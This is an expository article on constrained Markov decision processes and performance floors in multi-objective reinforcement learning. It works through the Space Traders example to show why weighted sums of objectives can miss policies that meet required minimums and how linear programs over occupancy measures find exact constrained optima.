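# Thresholds and constrained Markov decision processes as guarantees of minimum performance on each objective

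## Decision problems with several objectives, and what a floor is

A floor is a minimum level that a designer requires on one objective of a decision problem, whatever happens to the other objectives. For example, a reservoir operator may want to generate as much hydroelectric power as possible, but set a floor on the water that reaches farms downstream and rule out every operating plan that delivers less.

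Operations research and reinforcement learning both study problems of this kind. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program (the agent) learns from numerical rewards how to act. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021), most research in the area assumes either that there is a single objective or that a weighted sum can combine several objectives into one. Anyone who wants a floor has some reason to doubt the weighted sum, because it lets a large enough gain on one objective offset a loss on another. How far that doubt is justified depends on details of the underlying model, so the model comes first.

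### The Markov decision process

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, which goes back to the operations research of the 1950s. It consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step the agent observes its state, takes an action and collects a reward, which is a number. The transition probabilities specify how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

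These problems are hard because each action both brings an immediate reward and moves the agent to another state. As Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the agent may no longer be able to reach good rewards from that state.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a randomised policy chooses among actions by chance. The total reward that the agent collects during a run is the return. Since the transitions are random, the same policy can produce a different return each time, and the usual yardstick is the expected return, the average over runs:

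V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. It must be below 1 when a run never ends, since otherwise the sum could grow without limit. For a task with a fixed, small number of steps, it can equal 1, and the return is then the plain total of the rewards.

With finitely many states and actions and a single reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal, a result that Grand-Clément calls the fundamental theorem of Markov decision processes. This is convenient because randomised policies are hard to defend in public. Grand-Clément gives the example of a doctor whose treatment rule leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. With several objectives, however, a randomised policy can be strictly better than every deterministic one, as Hayes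 and colleagues note, and this causes much of the difficulty with floors.

### A list of rewards instead of one

A Markov decision process can represent several objectives if each step yields a list of rewards, one number per objective, instead of a single reward. The states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same. The expected return also becomes a list, and Vᵢ(π) denotes the expected return of policy π on objective i.

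Keeping a separate score for each objective is useful even without floors, because it makes decisions easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. If the robot uses one merged score, it can explain only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. With separate scores, it could tell its owner that swerving would have nearly eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then question the estimate for the dog, or decide that the added risk is acceptable.

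When each objective has its own reward, policies no longer have a single ranking from worst to best. With one reward, either one of two policies has the higher expected return or they tie. If there are separate rewards for safety and speed, the first policy may do better on safety and the second on speed, and the model doesn't define which policy is better overall.

One comparison does survive. A policy π Pareto-dominates a policy π′ if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

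Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every i, and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for at least one i.

Someone who cares only about these objectives has no reason to choose a dominated policy. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. It often contains many policies, and choosing among them requires more information about what people want.

### Space Traders

Space Traders is a small problem that shows all of this in numbers, and a reader can check every figure with a calculator. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) devised it in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* to show that a common family of learning methods can miss the best policy when transitions are random.

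A ship starts at planet A, carries a shipment to planet B, and returns to A with the payment. At both A and B, the agent chooses between three routes, called indirect, direct and teleport. The indirect route is slow and always works. The other two are faster but sometimes lose the ship, which ends the run. The two objectives are delivery success and time. For delivery success, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the ship gets back to A and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the probability of completing the trip. For time, the reward for each leg is minus its duration. The tables below show time as a positive number to be minimized, which is easier to read.

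| Leg | Route | Probability of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out, from A | Indirect | 1.00 | 12 | – | 12 |
| Out, from A | Direct | 0.90 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Out, from A | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Back, from B | Indirect | 1.00 | 10 | – | 10 |
| Back, from B | Direct | 0.90 | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| Back, from B | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

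Three routes out and three routes back make nine deterministic policies. Two letters identify each policy, the first for the route out and the second for the route back, so DI means direct out and indirect back.

Under DI, the outward leg reaches B after 6 units of time with probability 0.9, and the ship is lost after 1 unit with probability 0.1, so the expected time for this leg is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. The return leg takes 10 units and never fails, but it only happens if the ship reached B. The expected time for the whole trip is therefore 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5, and the probability of success is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

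The other eight are calculated the same way. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) lists these figures for its experiments on the problem. The last column comes from comparing the rows.

| Policy | Success | Expected time | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1.00 | 22 | – |
| ID | 0.90 | 19.9 | DI |
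| IT | 0.85 | 12 | TI |
| DI | 0.90 | 14.5 | – |
| DD | 0.81 | 12.61 | TI, IT |
| DT | 0.765 | 5.5 | – |
| TI | 0.85 | 8.5 | – |
| TD | 0.765 | 6.715 | DT |
| TT | 0.7225 | 0 | – |

ID and DI each take one safe leg and one direct leg, and both succeed nine times in ten, but ID takes 5.4 units longer on average. Part of the gap comes from the lengths of the legs. The rest comes from their order. DI takes the risky leg first, so the runs that fail do so early and never spend time on the slow leg. Since losing the ship stops the clock, a low expected time partly reflects lost ships as well as speed, which is one reason to want a separate requirement on success.

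Four of the nine policies (ID, IT, DD and TD) are dominated. The remaining five range from II, which is perfectly safe but takes 22 units of time, to TT, which is instantaneous but fails more than a quarter of the time.

Randomised policies add points between those of the deterministic policies. Suppose the agent flies direct to B, then tosses a fair coin to choose between the indirect route and the teleport. Its probability of success is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.8325 and its expected time is 5.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 10, halfway between DI and DT on both objectives. Other odds give other points on the line between the two. Allowing randomised policies also changes the front, because a mixture can dominate a deterministic policy that none of the other eight deterministic policies dominates.

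### Setting the floors

A floor on objective i is a number θᵢ together with the requirement Vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ. For a cost, the requirement is a maximum, which becomes a floor when the cost is written as a negative reward. For example, an expected time of at most 15 is an expected reward of at least −15. Papers formulate this differently. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, has one list of rewards and a separate list of costs, with a threshold for each cost. A policy is feasible if it meets every floor, and a problem is feasible if at least one such policy exists.

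Space Traders has two floors from here on:

- the probability of success must be at least 0.88;
- the expected time must be at most 15.

Vamplew and colleagues set only the success floor. The time limit is added here so that each objective has its own floor. Three of the nine deterministic policies (II, ID and DI) reach the success floor of 0.88, and all except II and ID stay within the time limit of 15 units. Only DI meets both requirements, with 0.02 to spare on success and half a unit to spare on time. If the success floor were 0.95, none of the nine would be feasible, since only II is that reliable and it takes 22 units.

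Both floors apply to averages over many runs, and a single run can break a limit that the average respects.

How much a floor reduces performance on the objective being maximised depends on where the floor is set. A floor that the agent would have met anyway causes no reduction. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026), a warehouse study, maximised one measure of throughput under four thresholds. Its policies largely satisfied the limit on robot capacity without any pressure to do so, but tightening the limit on manual capacity reduced throughput. In Space Traders, an agent that minimised only time would choose TT and finish instantly, so the success floor makes it take longer.

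A floor is also an unusual preference because no fixed value per unit of success can describe it. If the floor is 0.88, raising success from 0.87 to 0.88 makes an unacceptable policy acceptable, but raising it from 0.90 to 1.00 adds nothing as far as the floor is concerned. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes situations in which merging several objectives into one is undesirable, infeasible or impossible. The last case is the most worrying for floors because ordinary methods rely on rewards that add up step by step, and a pass-or-fail verdict on the total can't be split into steps.

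### Four ways to handle the objectives

There are four main ways to turn a list of expected returns into a choice of policy.

- A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results, which gives back an ordinary problem with one reward. It has no place for a floor as such, and on Space Traders no pair of weights makes DI the best of the nine policies.
- A constrained Markov decision process maximises one expected return and keeps the others at or above their floors. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* puts it in one line: maximise V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n. On Space Traders this could mean the shortest expected time among policies that succeed with probability 0.88 or more.
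- A thresholded lexicographic ordering compares policies on the most important objective first and ignores any amount above that objective's threshold. With success in first place and a threshold of 0.88, II and DI tie at the first comparison, and time decides between them.
- Satisficing accepts any policy that meets every floor and maximises nothing. Szepesvári's post treats the underlying question, whether any policy satisfies all the constraints, as a problem in its own right, under the name of the feasibility problem.

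## What a weighted sum of objectives can and cannot guarantee

DI is the only deterministic policy in Space Traders that meets both floors, but no weighted sum of success and time makes it the best choice. Simple arithmetic proves this, and a picture of the nine policies shows why the same thing happens in many other problems.

Doubling both weights doesn't change which policy scores highest, so only their ratio matters. The weight on time can stay at 1, and w can stand for the weight on success:

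score = w × (probability of success) − (expected time)

The weight w acts as an exchange rate between the two objectives. At w = 100, one percentage point of success is worth one unit of time.

### The best policy at each weight

| Weight on success (w) | Best policy | Success | Expected time | Floor missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 66.7 | TT | 0.7225 | 0 | Success |
| 66.7 to 90 | TI | 0.85 | 8.5 | Success |
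| Above 90 | II | 1.00 | 22 | Time |

The boundaries come from comparing neighbouring rows. TI takes 8.5 units longer than TT and adds 0.1275 to the probability of success, so TI is the better choice of the two once w exceeds 8.5 / 0.1275 = 66.7. II takes 13.5 units longer than TI and adds 0.15, so II is better than TI once w exceeds 13.5 / 0.15 = 90.

DI would have to beat both TI and II at the same weight. Compared with TI, it takes 6 more units of time and adds 0.05 to success, so it scores higher only if w is above 120. Compared with II, it saves 7.5 units of time and lowers success by 0.1, so it scores higher only if w is below 75. No weight satisfies both conditions. DI comes closest at w = 90, where it scores 66.5 and TI and II each score 68. DT, the other policy on the Pareto front that is missing from the table, also fails at every weight because it needs w above 129.4 to beat TT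 and below 35.3 to beat TI.

If a designer raises w slowly from 80 to 100, the agent switches at 90 from losing 15% of its ships to losing none, and its expected time jumps from 8.5 to 22. Careful tuning can't produce a result in between, except when the options tie at exactly 90.

### Why the best policy is a corner

Each of the nine policies is a point on a chart where success increases to the right and speed increases upwards, so TT is at the top left and II at the bottom right. Points with equal scores lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, more steeply for larger w. Higher scores lie on parallel lines further up and to the right, so the best policy is on the furthest of these lines that still touches a point.

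A rubber band stretched around the nine points would enclose their convex hull, which contains the results of every mixture of the nine policies. As the line slides out of the hull, it last touches a corner, or a whole edge if the line is parallel to that edge. The upper right side of the hull has three corners, TT, TI and II. DI lies inside the hull. It has a success probability of 0.9 and an expected time of 14.5, while the point with the same probability on the edge from TI to II has an expected time of 13.

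The argument also works without a picture. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* describes a mixture in which the agent follows TI with probability 0.65 and II with probability 0.35. The mixture succeeds with probability 0.9025 in an expected time of 13.225. Both figures are better than DI's, so the mixture scores higher than DI at every positive weight. The mixture's score is an average of the scores of TI and II, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. Therefore TI or II beats DI at every positive weight.

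The same reasoning applies to more than two objectives. If some mixture of other policies dominates a policy, no positive weights can make that policy the best.

For this reason, Hayes and colleagues distinguish two sets of candidates. If we know only that users prefer more of each objective, any policy on the Pareto front might be the one they want. If we also know that their preferences amount to a weighted sum, the only candidates are the policies that are best for some set of weights. Hayes and colleagues also call this smaller set the convex hull. Among the deterministic policies of Space Traders, five are on the Pareto front and three are in the convex hull.

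### What a heavy weight does secure

A large enough weight on one objective guarantees the floor for that objective. In Space Traders, the floor is a 0.88 probability of success, and any w above 90 makes success certain. The designer can find such a weight without comparing policies if they know that one policy always succeeds and takes at most T units of time on average. That policy scores at least w − T, while any policy below the floor, randomised or not, scores less than 0.88w. The agent therefore meets the floor whenever w is at least T / 0.12, which is 183.3 for the 22 units that II takes. A small enough weight likewise guarantees the time limit, since the expected time never exceeds 8.5 when w is below 90.

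The guarantee worsens performance on the other objective, time. II takes 22 units, while DI takes only 14.5 and also meets the success floor. An agent with a heavy weight on success still chooses II because each additional percentage point of success adds the same reward, whether it lies below or above the floor.

If success is the only objective with a required minimum and late deliveries do little harm, a heavy weight on success is a simple solution, because standard methods can solve the resulting problem.

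### The same weight in a changed environment

Suppose the designer sets w = 100. The agent chooses II and meets the success floor. Now suppose the indirect route out from A takes 20 units of time instead of 12, and nothing else changes. The expected time of II rises from 22 to 30.

| Policy | Success | Time before | Score before (w = 100) | Time after | Score after (w = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
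| TT | 0.7225 | 0 | 72.25 | 0 | 72.25 |
| TI | 0.85 | 8.5 | 76.5 | 8.5 | 76.5 |
| DI | 0.90 | 14.5 | 75.5 | 14.5 | 75.5 |
| II | 1.00 | 22 | 78 | 30 | 70 |

The agent now chooses TI, and its probability of success falls to 0.85, below the floor. At the exchange rate of 100, the safe route's higher probability of success no longer makes up for its worse performance on the other objective. Neither the teleport's safety nor the level of success the designer wants has changed. A designer who had stated the two floors directly would have nothing to revise, because DI still meets both.

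The longer route also allows a weighted sum to select DI. With II further away, DI lies beyond the line from TI to II, which makes it a corner of the hull and the best policy for any w between 120 and 155. A weight of 130 therefore gives a policy that meets both floors in the new environment, but in the old one it gives II, which breaks the time limit.

So whether a weight works, and whether any working weight exists, depends on the environment as well as on what the designer wants. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that suitable weights depend on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent normally doesn't know. A generous safety margin helps with a single floor. For example, a designer who had allowed for a safe policy of up to 30 units would have set w to 30 / 0.12 = 250, and the agent would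 have kept choosing II in both environments. But this only works if the designer can foresee the worst case, and it makes the agent give even less weight to saving time.

### Dents in the Pareto front

DI lies in a concave region of the Pareto front, where the front bends inwards between two corners. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, argued that such limitations are fundamental to scalarisation, which merges several objectives into a single number. They supported the argument with three new test problems whose Pareto fronts are known.

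Experiments show how much of a Pareto front a weighted sum can miss. *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) uses a problem called Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine looks for one of ten treasures. The two objectives are the value of the treasure and the time taken to reach it, and the more valuable treasures lie further from the start. The best route to each treasure is on the Pareto front, so there are ten policies to find, but the whole front is concave.

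Van Moffaert and colleagues ran a learning agent with eleven weight settings, and it found only two of the ten policies, the one that reaches the most valuable treasure and the one that reaches the nearest. Seven settings led to one of these policies and four to the other.

The same study also tested the Chebyshev function, which penalises only the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal value across the objectives. With this score the agent found eight of the ten policies. The gap was smaller on a second problem, in which a car has to escape from a valley and the Pareto front has both convex and concave parts. There, using 64 weight settings each, weighted sums found 25 non-dominated policies and the Chebyshev function found 38. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compared several algorithms in discrete environments and also concluded that scalarisation often approximates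 the Pareto front poorly.

The Chebyshev function is useful for finding more of the front, but it sets no minimum for any objective either. In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) come closer to enforcing one by proposing a method that uses constraints to search the front. They note that the earlier Chebyshev work came without theoretical guarantees.

At each step the method picks a reference point, which in effect sets a floor for each objective, and looks for a policy that exceeds every floor. If the search succeeds, the policy joins the front, and the method discards all results that are worse than the new policy on every objective or better on every one. If the search fails, the method discards all results that exceed the reference point on every objective. Röpke and colleagues prove that this converges to the Pareto front, whether or not the front is convex, provided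 the search at each step is reliable. On Space Traders, a reference point with success of 0.88 and a time of 15 would lead to DI, the policy that no weights can reach.

### What randomised policies change

All of these dents are between deterministic policies. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with randomised policies, which let the agent choose its actions by chance, the set of achievable returns is convex and so has no dents. If two returns are achievable, so is every return on the straight line between them. They write that researchers had taken the set to be irregular in shape for more than a decade, and they trace this belief to the 2008 paper by Vamplew and colleagues and later surveys.

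An agent can reach a point on that line by choosing between two complete policies at random before each run. Lu and colleagues showed that a single policy with fixed action probabilities in each state can achieve the same averages. Such a policy is easy to find for the mixture of TI and II, because both take the indirect route back. The agent only has to randomise at planet A, where it teleports with probability 0.65 and takes the indirect route with probability 0.35.

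*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that the achievable set is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. The Pareto front lies on its surface, according to *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024). Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this to show that if a user always prefers an improvement in any objective, some mixture of at most K deterministic policies is optimal for that user, where K is the number of objectives.

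Lu and colleagues proved that when the set of achievable results is convex, every Pareto-optimal result is optimal for at least one set of weights. DI is then no longer a counterexample, because the mixture of TI and II dominates it and also meets both floors. For applications that tolerate randomised policies, Ding and colleagues accept this remedy, in which the designer uses weights to find the policies at the corners of the set and then mixes them.

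Stochastic policies are unsuitable for many applications. Röpke and colleagues give safety, accountability and interpretability as reasons to require deterministic policies, but under that requirement the concave regions of the Pareto front return.

Even where randomized policies are acceptable, the right weights are hard to use. Lu and colleagues point out that almost every set of weights still selects a corner of the polytope, because only weights exactly perpendicular to an edge or face make any other point optimal. The slightest error in those weights leaves only a corner optimal. With the exact weights, all the policies on that edge or face tie, and a learning algorithm may return any of them.

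Lu and colleagues propose adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus bends the flat edges outwards, so that each set of weights has a single best result and a small change in the weights produces a small change in the result. On four simulated robots, their algorithm achieved higher average returns across randomly chosen weights than earlier methods based on weighted sums. On one of the robots, however, the largest bonus they tried lowered the final performance, because the agent was optimising something too far from the original objectives. Even with the bonus, the designer still has to find the weights that correspond to the floors, and those weights depend on the environment.

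### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues constructed a small problem in which weights fail even though the agent may randomise and the achievable set is convex. A robot must monitor two regions, R1 and R2, which are connected through a third state, R0. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2, and from either region it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and, subject to that, as much time as possible in R0. Returns are long-run averages, so the return for each state is the fraction of time the robot spends there.

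The solution is for the robot to toss a fair coin at every step to choose between the two available moves. In the long run it spends a third of its time in each of the three states. No policy that meets the floors can do better, because the two floors together take up two thirds of the time.

If we replace the floors with weights, the robot earns 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. It maximises its average reward, and there are five cases to check.

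- **Both weights are below 1.** R0 is the most valuable state, so the robot returns to it every second step. That leaves half of its time for two regions that need two thirds between them.
- **One weight is above 1 and larger than the other.** The robot goes to that region and stays there for good, and the other region gets no time at all.
- **One weight is exactly 1 and the other is below 1.** The robot avoids the region with the lower weight, since every visit reduces its average.
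- **The weights are equal and above 1.** The robot settles permanently in one of the two regions and never goes back to R0. If it picks the region by tossing a coin, each region gets half the time on average over many runs, which technically meets both floors. But R0 gets nothing, when it could have had a third.
- **Both weights are exactly 1.** Every state is worth the same, so every policy earns the same average reward. The coin-tossing policy is optimal, but so is sitting in R1 forever.

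Calvo-Fullana and colleagues leave out the third and fourth cases, but neither changes their conclusion. The only weights that make the right policy optimal also make every other policy optimal, so they can't be used to find it.

The three fractions of time always add up to 1, so all achievable results lie on one flat surface. Its four corners are staying in R1, staying in R2, alternating between R0 and R1, and alternating between R0 and R2. The required result, a third of the time in each state, is in the interior of this surface. The weighted sum fails because an interior point can be optimal only if the vector of weights is perpendicular to the surface, and then every other point is optimal as well.

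The example is tiny, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a reason to expect the same difficulty elsewhere. A problem with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, while the best policy under floors is often randomised. In those cases, even with the right weights, the policy the designer wants gets the same weighted score as at least one deterministic policy.

In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn against fixing the weight, even at its best possible value, and treating the remaining problem as an ordinary one. This mistake is known as the scalarization fallacy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a solution that keeps changing the weights while the agent acts.

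### Ranking the other policies

A designer could also set the original objectives aside and write a new reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some single reward. In Space Traders, a reward of 1 for flying direct from A and 1 for taking the indirect route from B would make DI the best policy. But to write such a reward, the designer must already know which policy they want.

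Skalse and Abate therefore set a harder test. A single reward must rank all policies in the same order as a floor does. They chose this test because learning algorithms rarely find the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. Their ranking puts every policy that meets the floor above every policy that misses it. It orders the policies that miss the floor by their performance on the objective with the floor, and those that meet it by their performance on the other objective.

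If any single reward reproduces a ranking of policies based on several objectives, some weighted sum of those objectives provably does too. No weighted sum reproduces a ranking based on two objectives with a floor on one, except in trivial cases: every policy meets the floor, no policy exceeds it, or both objectives already rank all policies in the same order.

Three policies from the original Space Traders problem show the conflict between a success floor and a weighted sum. With a floor of 0.88, DI ranks above II because both meet the floor and DI is faster, and II ranks above TI because TI misses the floor. A weighted sum ranks DI above II only if w is below 75, and II above TI only if w is above 90, so no single value of w gives both rankings.

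## Constrained Markov decision processes and their exact solution

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps each of the n floors as a separate requirement instead of converting it into a weight:

maximise V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

All the expected returns are averages over the same starting distribution μ, where μ(s) is the probability that a run starts in state s. The search covers every policy, including randomised ones and those whose actions depend on earlier parts of the run. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* credits most of the basic theory to Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook.

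Designers usually know what level of performance they need, but tuning weights to reach it can be as hard as the learning problem itself, as Paternain, Chamon and colleagues point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019).

In Space Traders, the problem is to minimise expected time subject to a success probability of at least 0.88. The time limit of 15 can be left out at first because the solution easily satisfies it.

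### Occupancy measures

If the agent chooses its routes at random, its probability of success is the probability of reaching B times the probability of getting home from B. Both factors depend on the policy, and a product of unknowns is awkward to optimise, but a change of variables removes it.

The occupancy measure x(s, a) of a policy is how often, on average, the policy visits state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted:

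x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × (probability of being in s and taking a at step t)

Space Traders has no discounting and the agent makes at most one choice at each planet, so x(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s during a run. Under DI, x(A, direct) = 1, x(B, indirect) = 0.9, and the other four values are 0.

Every expected return is a weighted sum of these numbers. The expected reward at step t is the probability of each state and action at that step, times the reward for it, added over all states and actions. Adding up the steps and grouping the terms by state and action gives

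Vᵢ(π) = Σ x(s, a) × rᵢ(s, a)

where rᵢ(s, a) is the average reward on objective i for taking a in s. The rewards are known constants, so the return is linear in x, and a floor on the return is a linear inequality in x.

Not every list of numbers is an occupancy measure. Visits to a state have to equal the runs that start there plus the arrivals from other steps:

Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ × Σ P(s | s′, a′) × x(s′, a′) for every state s

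Here P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking a′ in s′, and the sum on the right runs over all s′ and a′. These are the flow equations. For runs with a fixed number of steps, *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses a separate set of equations for each step, which make visits at one step equal arrivals from the step before.

Conversely, any non-negative x that satisfies the flow equations belongs to some policy, and a division recovers it:

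π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′ in s

In a state that the agent never visits, any action will do.

The same division shows that a CMDP doesn't require a policy with memory. Szepesvári's post proves that dividing any policy's occupancy measure in this way gives a new policy that depends only on the current state but has the same occupancy measure, and so the same return on every objective. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006) similarly showed in *Markov decision processes with multiple objectives* that policies without memory can reach every Pareto-optimal point, although they may have to randomise.

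This leaves a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard algorithms solve linear programs exactly, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Paternain and colleagues write the same program for continuous states and actions, using integrals instead of sums.

### The exact solution of Space Traders

With I, D and T for the three routes, the linear program has six unknowns. It minimises the expected time

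12 x(A,I) + 5.5 x(A,D) + 0 x(A,T) + 10 x(B,I) + 7.9 x(B,D) + 0 x(B,T)

subject to three conditions, with no unknown below zero:

- x(A,I) + x(A,D) + x(A,T) = 1, because every run starts at A;
- x(B,I) + x(B,D) + x(B,T) = x(A,I) + 0.9 x(A,D) + 0.85 x(A,T), because a ship can leave B only if it got there;
- x(B,I) + 0.9 x(B,D) + 0.85 x(B,T) ≥ 0.88, which is the success floor.

| Choice | Occupancy under DI | Occupancy at the optimum | Optimal policy |
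|---|---|---|---|
| A, indirect | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A, direct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, teleport | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B, indirect | 0.9 | 0.88 | 1 |
| B, direct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, teleport | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The optimal agent teleports out with probability 0.8, takes the indirect route out with probability 0.2, and always returns by the indirect route. It reaches B with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.88 and never fails after that. Its expected time is 0.2 × 12 + 0.88 × 10 = 11.2, compared with 14.5 for DI, the best deterministic policy.

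Readers can confirm that 11.2 is the minimum without relying on the solver. With a weight of 90 on success, the score 90 × success − time is at most 68 for every policy, randomised or not. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.88 or more therefore needs at least 90 × 0.88 − 68 = 11.2 units of time. The weight of 90 is the Lagrange multiplier of the success floor, so around 0.88, each extra percentage point of required success adds 0.9 units to the minimum time.

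The designer could instead maximise success and limit time. With a limit of 15 units, the best policy takes the indirect route out with probability 0.481 and otherwise teleports. It again takes the indirect route back, and succeeds with probability 0.922. No policy, even a randomised one, can therefore meet both this time limit and a success floor of 0.95, and a solver given both would report that the problem is infeasible.

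If the indirect route out slows from 12 units to 20, the change that made the weight of 100 fail, the linear program gives a different mixture, which chooses direct with probability 0.6 and teleport with probability 0.4. This mixture still succeeds with probability 0.88, and its expected time is 12.1.

This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the probabilities in the program. If the teleport out works 80% of the time instead of 85%, the original solution succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 and misses the floor. DI never teleports, so it would still succeed nine times in ten. The optimum of a CMDP tends to lie exactly on a floor, which leaves no room for such errors, so a cautious designer would set the floor somewhat higher than the level they need.

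### How the constraint changes the problem

Szepesvári uses a problem with two states, L and R, to show how a floor changes the theory. In L the agent can stay or move right, and in R it can only stay.

| State and action | Reward to maximise | Reward with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 0 | 0 |
| L, move right | 1 | −1 |
| R, stay | 1 | 1 |

The floor is zero, and for simplicity only the first step counts (γ = 0). Let β be the probability that a run starts in L, and q the probability that the agent moves right from there. The expected return to maximise is (1 − β) + βq, and the one with the floor is (1 − β) − βq. Moving right more often raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount, so the agent should move right as often as the floor allows. When β is at least 0.5, this means q = (1 − β) / β.

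| β | Best q | Return of the best policy | Return of the best deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.961 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When β is strictly between 0.5 and 1, the optimal policy must randomise, because always moving right violates the floor and never moving right gives up reward that the floor would allow.

The best policy also depends on where runs tend to start. An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is optimal for every starting distribution, so a designer can solve it without knowing β. In this constrained example, runs that start in R earn a surplus on the reward with the floor, which offsets the losses of runs that start in L. A policy computed for β = 0.51 therefore falls below the floor if β is actually 0.75.

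Finally, the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best randomised one. At β = 0.51 the deterministic policy earns 0.49, the same as the worst policy, while the randomised one earns 0.98. As β approaches 0.5 from above, ruling out randomisation loses nearly the whole difference between the best and the worst policy.

Backward induction, the usual method for solving unconstrained problems, also fails here. It finds the best action at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on, but the equations behind it do not hold under constraints, as *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes.

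In Space Traders, someone who started at B and applied the 0.88 floor to the return leg alone would choose the teleport with probability 0.8 and the indirect route with probability 0.2. That uses up all the permitted risk, so the outward leg must carry none. The whole trip then succeeds with probability 0.88 and takes an expected time of 12 + 2 = 14, which is 2.8 units more than the optimum. Taking the same gamble on the outward leg is better because ships that fail there never spend time on the slow route home, but someone planning only from B cannot take this into account.

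*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) found that under constraints on how often the agent takes each action in each state, the only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle of optimality. This principle holds that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached.

### How much randomness the optimum needs

With n floors, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. A linear program that has a solution always has one at a corner, where the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of flow equations plus the number of floors. There is one flow equation per state, and each state the agent visits has at least one non-zero unknown, which leaves at most n extra actions. Space Traders has two states and one floor, and its solution has three non-zero unknowns.

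*Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) extended the bound on extra actions to problems with countably infinite state spaces. An agent that randomises in only one state may still randomise forever, because it can keep returning to that state. The paper also showed that some optimal policies avoid this by randomising only before a certain step and following a fixed deterministic rule afterwards.

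A single random draw between complete policies can also be enough, and the draw never needs more policies than there are objectives. For problems with long-run average costs in which the agent can steer from any state to any other, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens this limit to r + 1 deterministic policies, where r is the number of independent constraints that the optimum meets exactly. In Space Traders, r is 1 and the two policies are TI and II. The operator can make the draw before launch and give the crew a fixed flight plan.

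### Finding the best deterministic policy

A designer who requires a deterministic policy can no longer use the linear program, because its solution may randomise. Listing every deterministic policy is easy in Space Traders, which has nine, but a problem with three actions in each of 20 states has about 3.5 billion.

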